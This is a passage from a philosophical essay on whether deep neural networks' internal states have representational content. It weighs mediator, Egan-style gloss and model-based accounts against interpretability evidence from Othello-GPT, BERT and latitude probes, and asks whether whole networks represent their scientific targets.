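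*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, sets out three options for a theory of representation in AI. The best theories of representation in animals might apply to AI unchanged, they might apply after some changes, or AI might need substantially different theories.

If existing theories apply unchanged, "represents" means the same for a language model as for a frog. According to the abstract, this is unlikely because current models mostly lack direct contact with the world and did not evolve by natural selection. It is also unclear whether their training counts as the kind of learning that gives internal states functions. If it doesn't, claims that a language model represents the Golden Gate Bridge would be false, however good the experiments behind them. Shea is more optimistic and holds that accounts like his apply equally well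 to deep networks.

Changing existing theories would require that indirect links through human texts and photographs be sufficient for content, and that training count as a suitable form of selection. "Represents" would still imply that a state is about something and can be wrong. But researchers would also have to show that training selected states for tracking the world and not just what people say about it. If they can't, then according to the abstract, AI representations would represent only how certain groups of people represent things. "The model represents the bridge" would then be shorthand for "the model represents how people represent the bridge".

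A substantially different theory would make "represents" a new technical term when researchers apply it to AI. The abstract warns that such a theory might turn out to rely on information and selection after all, which would make it a modified version of the old ones. If it didn't, researchers would need a new justification for borrowing methods and explanations from cognitive science. The abstract still encourages philosophers to try to develop one.

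Coelho Mollo and Millière also take this possibility seriously. They say that a theory of content for neural networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states carry content, and help predict what interventions will do. They add that the content might be alien, because a model may track features of the world that matter for its predictions or rewards but match no human concept. A theory could allow for such content and still treat representation as intentional. But if it did not allow for error, "represents" would mean little more than that a state carries information and affects the output.

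## Whether the claims can be restated without content

If "represents" adds little to "carries information and affects the output", researchers could say the plainer thing and drop the word. Whether they would lose anything bears on the main argument that their vocabulary is intentional:

1. Interpretability researchers explain a network's outputs by citing what its internal states stand for.
2. A state that stands for something can be correct or incorrect.
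3. A notion that brings conditions of correctness with it is intentional.
4. So these explanations rely on an intentional notion.

Premise 3 is too broad, because a heart that beats irregularly isn't working correctly, yet a heart isn't about anything. The premise should say that a notion is intentional if the correctness of one thing depends on how something else is, as the correctness of a map depends on the city. With that change the argument is valid, but it shows only what the explanations assume, not that those assumptions are true. For example, someone who explains a fever by a curse assumes that there are curses, which may not exist.

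Critics of premise 1 offer explanations that don't mention what any state stands for. Critics of premise 2 hold that a state is correct or incorrect only relative to someone's interpretation. One can also accept the whole argument and add that the content comes from the people who study the network.

### Causal mediators

Krakauer and Ramsey doubt that anyone needs the explanations in premise 1. They argue, in a 2026 paper on causal mediators summarised by Sprevak and Fallon, that Pohl and others have overstated what scientists gain by positing neural representations. Described as a causal mediator, the dog detector's state $a$ passes the picture's influence on to the answer. The state is 1 for pictures of dogs and for the picture of the wolf, and the network answers "yes" whenever it is 1. This explains the "yes" to the wolf without mentioning what $a$ is about.

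In a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?*, Krakauer insisted that people have mental representations. He said that anyone who doubts it should spend a week on a neurology ward, where they would see patients who have lost that ability through disease. But he objects to how neuroscientists came to use the same word for neural activity that merely correlates with a stimulus.

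Mediation itself can be hard to establish. Jones and Kording (2019) point out that neuroscientists assume it in the language they use, although most of their tools are unsuited to showing it. Interpretability researchers can test for it more easily because they can change any activation and run the network again. The mediator vocabulary is therefore attractive for AI, since researchers who use it claim about as much as their experiments show.

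According to Sprevak and Fallon, Kenneth Aizawa offers another defence of neural representations. He thinks scientists can infer them as the explanation of observed behaviour, just as they infer other states they haven't measured. This argument looks less promising for an artificial neural network, because researchers can already record every activation and only the content is left to infer.

Talk of mediators might leave out why neuroscientists single out one cause of brain activity from many, a practice that *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) discusses. A face affects the brain's face area only through light, the retina and several earlier stages of vision. All of these help cause the area's activity, but neuroscientists mention only the face. According to the essay, calling the activity a representation of a face is a convenient way to justify this. The essay draws a parallel with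 Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes in biology. Shortening days trigger a bird's migration (the proximate cause), but birds migrate in autumn because ancestors that left before winter survived (the ultimate cause).

The convenience of a description is a weak reason to attribute content, though. People say that smoking causes cancer without mentioning the chemistry in between, and they don't suppose that a tumour is about cigarettes. Likewise, a researcher can say that dogs make $a$ equal to 1 without mentioning the pixels, because she wants the network to detect dogs.

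### Computation without content

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that a physical system can compute even if its states don't stand for anything. On his account, a system computes if it has the function of manipulating its internal states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states, such as high and low voltage. A circuit can therefore add even if its voltages don't stand for numbers. If he is right, a mediator account can include what a network computes, because we can describe the network's algorithm without saying what any of its variables stands for.

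One difficulty is that the same physical differences can fit more than one computation. Suppose a device outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

| Inputs | Output | Reading 5 volts as 1 | Reading 5 volts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 or 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 or 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 or 1 gives 1 |
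| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 or 0 gives 0 |

The device computes "and" on the first reading and "or" on the second. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir raises this kind of indeterminacy as an objection to accounts that do without content. He notes that the indeterminacy can extend to the entire system, so looking at the larger system around the device may not settle which function it computes. Some philosophers then appeal to the environment, and others to the perspective of whoever is giving the explanation.

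The choice between the two readings hardly matters for predicting the device, because both give the same voltages. It matters more if we want to say what the device does for someone. If two keys each raise one input to 5 volts, and a vault opens when the output is 5 volts, it is natural to describe the device as computing "and". But the keys and the vault are what make this description natural, and we can mention them without claiming that a voltage is *about* a key.

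### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that scientists talk about what internal states stand for, but she rejects premise 2 because she denies that the states have conditions of correctness apart from that talk. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* separates the theory of a cognitive capacity from an informal *gloss* on it. The theory specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical structures that carry it out. It also includes facts about the normal environment, such as which outside properties reliably accompany which internal states.

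Egan's simplest example is a machine that adds. We pair its physical states with numbers so that its final state is always paired with the sum of the numbers paired with its inputs. Egan sees little point in asking whether the states *really* represent those numbers. The pairing succeeds if it correctly describes the machine's causal organisation.

For the dog detector, the theory would give the arithmetic from pixels to $a$ and from $a$ to the answer. It would add that in the photographs people normally use, the pixels that make $a$ equal to 1 nearly always come from dogs. That is enough to explain why the detector succeeds. The gloss "$a$ represents dogs" lets us sort the runs into accurate ones and mistakes. It also connects the arithmetic with the ability we set out to explain, which we described from the start as recognising dogs. The gloss, and therefore which runs count as mistakes,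 depends on what the theorist wants to explain.

Egan treats the frog the same way. A theorist may say that its state means "fly" when she studies the frog's place in its environment, "food" when she studies how snapping helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" when she studies how the mechanism works.

One reader of Egan's summary objected that her theory is no more neutral than her gloss, since calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it. Egan replied that scientists do use intentional terms to describe what they want to explain, but that the explanation itself need not be intentional. That seems right. A psychologist can explain why people report seeing ghosts without assuming that ghosts exist. Similarly, "BERT judged the sentence ungrammatical" describes an output by what its label means to users, but the explanation of that output could be purely arithmetical.

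Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think that realism about vehicles is in tension with a merely practical view of content. One reason is that a vehicle is by definition something that carries content, so it is hard to see how the vehicle could be real and the content optional. Egan can partly answer this by describing the structures in causal terms and not calling them vehicles.

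Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies to Egan with a case from the laboratory. In 2017 Chang and Tsao recorded from cells in macaques' brains that respond to faces. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (such as the position of the hairline and eyes) and 25 for its appearance (such as the texture of the skin). A cell's response depended on

$$w \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{50} w_i x_i ,$$

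where $x$ describes the face and $w$ records how strongly the cell responds to each number. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance. Both kinds compute the same function, a dot product, so Heemskerk argues that the scientists must be telling them apart by their content. Egan might answer that the two kinds have different values of $w$. Heemskerk's response is that no mathematical principle determines those values, only the aspects of real faces to which the cells respond. If we don't mention those aspects, we leave face recognition unexplained.

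Heemskerk is right that the explanation has to mention shape and appearance, but it doesn't follow that the cells can be wrong about them. We can distinguish the two kinds of cells by saying that one kind responds to the positions of landmarks and the other to the skin, and Egan's theory can include such facts among its facts about the environment. Heemskerk also restricts content to what later brain areas can decode. This sensibly excludes information that only the experimenter can extract, but the restriction still concerns causes and effects and doesn't introduce a standard of correctness.

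Someone who accepts all four steps can still deny that the network has content of its own. The content might be derived, like that of a clock's hands. Derived content can't explain what the network did, but it explains what people do after reading it. A clock's being wrong explains why its owner missed a train, but not why its hands are where they are.

### Edits that make sense only in terms of content

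The most impressive evidence on the other side comes from changing a state and observing the effects. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes several notions of representation, including thoughts that people can report, patterns of activity that researchers identify by correlation, and states whose role is to stand for something. In another work, which Yetman quotes, she writes that changing a representation should change behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". Lampinen and colleagues apply a similar test to the networks they study, counting a pattern as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and changing it has the expected effect.

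Othello-GPT is a good test case. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. Suppose that in one game four neighbouring squares are empty, theirs, theirs and empty, and no other squares matter. Changing the third square from "theirs" to "mine" makes the first square a legal move. In another game the same four squares are empty, empty, theirs and mine. The same change makes the second square illegal, because it leaves nothing to trap.

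Adding the same vector should therefore make one move more likely in the first game and a different move less likely in the second. Someone who knew only the vector and the two outputs would see no connection between the effects. The description "the vector turns this piece from theirs to mine" predicts both, along with the effects in games nobody has tried.

That is a strong reason to mention the board, but we can do so without implying that the network's state is about it. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, explains how, with examples such as the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with gears for calculating astronomical relationships. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, in terms of the moon's uneven motion because that motion is a good model of how the part moves, whether or not the part represents the moon in a sense that would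 satisfy a philosopher. Richmond thinks neuroscientists do the same when they say that brain cells represent faces or places. They borrow a structure from the environment and use it as a model of causes and effects in the brain. On this view, the researchers who edited Othello-GPT were using the board as a model of the network.

Richmond doesn't offer this as a definition of representation, and it would fail as one. One person's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, is an excellent model of another person's, so everyone's hippocampus would represent everyone else's. He argues that we can understand how such explanations work without a definition, just as an ecologist can explain a change in the number of fish by a loss of trees, although biologists have no good definition of "fish" or "tree".

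He still counts himself a realist, because the brain states exist and the causal claims about them can be true. Scientists have observed and manipulated representations, but he denies that this shows there is a special property of representing. Stubbing your toe on a tree shows that something is there, but it doesn't show that all trees share an essence. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, likewise holds that representations remain posits of a theory even when scientists can manipulate them. Steering experiments also don't show that there is a special property of representing.

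Richmond's account also covers how scientists talk about error. Face cells sometimes respond to things that aren't faces, so a model in which they respond to faces is, strictly speaking, inaccurate. Scientists keep the model because it captures the successes they want to explain, and they call the exceptions misrepresentations. When the exceptions are interesting, as when people see faces in electrical outlets, scientists can model those too.

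The choice of model isn't arbitrary. Activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates both with where the mouse is and with which way it is about to turn. But it correlates with the turn only because mice tend to move to one side before turning. Richmond takes this as a reason to prefer describing the activity in terms of location.

He compares misrepresentations to crystals that mineralogists call imperfect because they depart from an ideal form. The comparison shows a problem with his view, since an imperfect crystal isn't wrong about anything. If "BERT's state was wrong" means only that the state was an exception to a useful model, then calling it "wrong" is no longer a sign that the state was about something.

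### Two claims rewritten

Claims about correlation are easy to restate without content. For example, "The model represents the latitude of places" becomes the claim that a weighted sum of the activation at the last token of a place's name predicts the place's latitude, including for places the researchers left out when they fitted the weights. If experiments support it, we can add that moving the activation along the direction given by those weights changes the model's answers about where the place is.

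The new version still mentions the place a name refers to, but the link between name and place comes from English speakers, not from the activation. Even Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast between a map in the model and a map in the probe can be restated without content, because it concerns whether the activations themselves vary with latitude inside a country.

The claim "BERT rejected the sentence because it took 'waltzes' for a verb" is harder to restate without content. In the mechanical version, the activation at "waltzes" fell on the verb side of a boundary, and this affected the verdict. An engineer could predict and control BERT's verdict equally well with either version, but the mechanical one doesn't describe a mistake.

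Statistics alone can't identify the mistake as an activation that is unusual for a noun, because whether it is unusual depends on which nouns we compare it with. Suppose BERT has trouble with plural nouns that can also be verbs, such as "waltzes", "walks" and "drinks", and gives 60 out of 100 of them verb-side activations. Verb-side activations are then usual for these words, and the 40 nouns that BERT got right are the exceptions. To count the 60 as mistakes, we have to compare them with nouns in general, and the frequencies don't establish that this is the right comparison.

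We could say instead that the activation failed to match a linguist's label, which picks out the right 60 cases. But a mismatch is a mistake only if the state is supposed to match that label rather than another, such as "ends in -s". To explain why it is supposed to match that one, we still need either a researcher's purposes, as on Egan's view, or a function acquired in training.

Giving up the claim that a state is mistaken loses less explanatory power than one might expect. Suppose Othello-GPT is playing the first of the two games above and illegally chooses the first square. The third piece is "theirs", but the state for it has the value it usually has when the piece is "mine", and the first square would be legal if the piece were "mine". This explains why the model made that illegal move rather than another, without assuming that the state is wrong about the board.

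We can even partly locate a fault. The dog detector's $a$ is 1 for both dogs and the wolf, so no change to the last layer could make the outputs differ, and a repair has to come earlier. If $a$ had been 0.9 for the wolf and 1 for dogs, changing the last layer would have been enough. These are facts about the mechanism, but we call the change a *repair* only because we want the detector to output "no" for wolves.

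People who defend content often say that a description without it won't extend to new inputs, but this depends on how much we remove. If we remove every mention of nouns, boards and latitude and keep only the weights and activations, the description still covers any new input, since anyone can run the arithmetic, but it doesn't help anyone predict the result without running it. Yetman borrows an example from Shea about a squirrel that reliably reaches a bird feeder under varying conditions. An account of its nerves and muscles would vary with the conditions, but one that attributes to it a goal and a sense of where things are covers them all. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, also argue that questions about computation and representation are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

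However, a description that names properties without attributing content also generalises. For example, "This state is high for verbs and low for nouns, and the verdict depends on it" lets us predict what will happen with an untested noun. The table compares the three ways of describing a network.

| What a researcher wants to do | With content | With properties but no content | With numbers only |
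|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a new input | Yes | Yes | Only by running the arithmetic |
| Choose an edit that will change the output | Yes | Yes | Only by calculation or trial and error |
| Explain why a model made one error and not another | Yes | Yes | Only as a chain of sums |
| Call an internal state wrong | Yes | Only relative to a label someone chose | No |

The need to explain errors therefore supports premise 1 only where the explanation is that the state itself was mistaken, as in Harding's account of BERT. A researcher who means only what is in the middle column could stop using the word "represents" and lose mainly brevity. Speaking about the corresponding habit in neuroscience, Cao said in the discussion Middlebrooks hosted that scientists should be allowed to keep the word for things that have little to do with mental representation, and that the harm comes from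 equivocating between the two senses.

### Whole networks as scientific models

Philosophers of science also ask whether a *whole* network represents what scientists use it to study. A network trained on weather records might represent the atmosphere the way a scale model represents a bridge. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, calls this the relational sense of "representation" and contrasts it with a functional sense, in which an activation is a representation because of what it does inside the network.

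Duede argues that trained networks do represent their targets in the relational sense, because scientists take the numbers at the input and output to denote quantities in the world, such as a height in centimetres. But he thinks they do so only as highly idealised models. In a linear regression,

$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \varepsilon ,$$

nearly every variable corresponds to some aspect of the target. Duede found no good reason to believe the same of a network's hidden units and weights. He compares networks to lattice gas models, which treat a fluid as if it existed on a two-dimensional grid and moved in separate ticks of time. These models reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, although real fluids have no grid. The directions that researchers have since found with sparse autoencoders may make some networks less idealised than Duede supposed, but only if those directions belong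 to the network and not just to the autoencoder.

Kieval is more sceptical in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, part of a debate that also includes work by Tamir and Shech. Scientists usually learn from a model by taking its parts to stand for parts of the target and reasoning about them. With an off-the-shelf network, they just put in data and read off a prediction. If representing a target requires a mapping between parts, such a network doesn't represent its target. If it requires only that scientists can draw conclusions about the target from the output, the network may qualify, but this requirement is so easy to meet that the notion of representation risks becoming trivial.

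Kieval thinks networks can do better when theory guides their design. For example, chemists know that rotating an isolated molecule doesn't change its energy, so they can build a network whose predicted energy never changes when the molecule is rotated. Their background knowledge gives them some reason to think that what the network learns reflects the structure of real molecules.

Whether a whole network represents its target is independent of whether its internal states have content. Kieval notes that probes and activation patching help explain what a network is doing, which need not explain the phenomenon the network predicts. A direction in the weather network could pass every test for representing storms without helping a meteorologist understand how storms form. Conversely, the network might count as a model of the atmosphere simply because meteorologists use it as one, just as a salt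 cellar can stand for a car when someone describes an accident over dinner, even though the grains of salt don't represent parts of the car.
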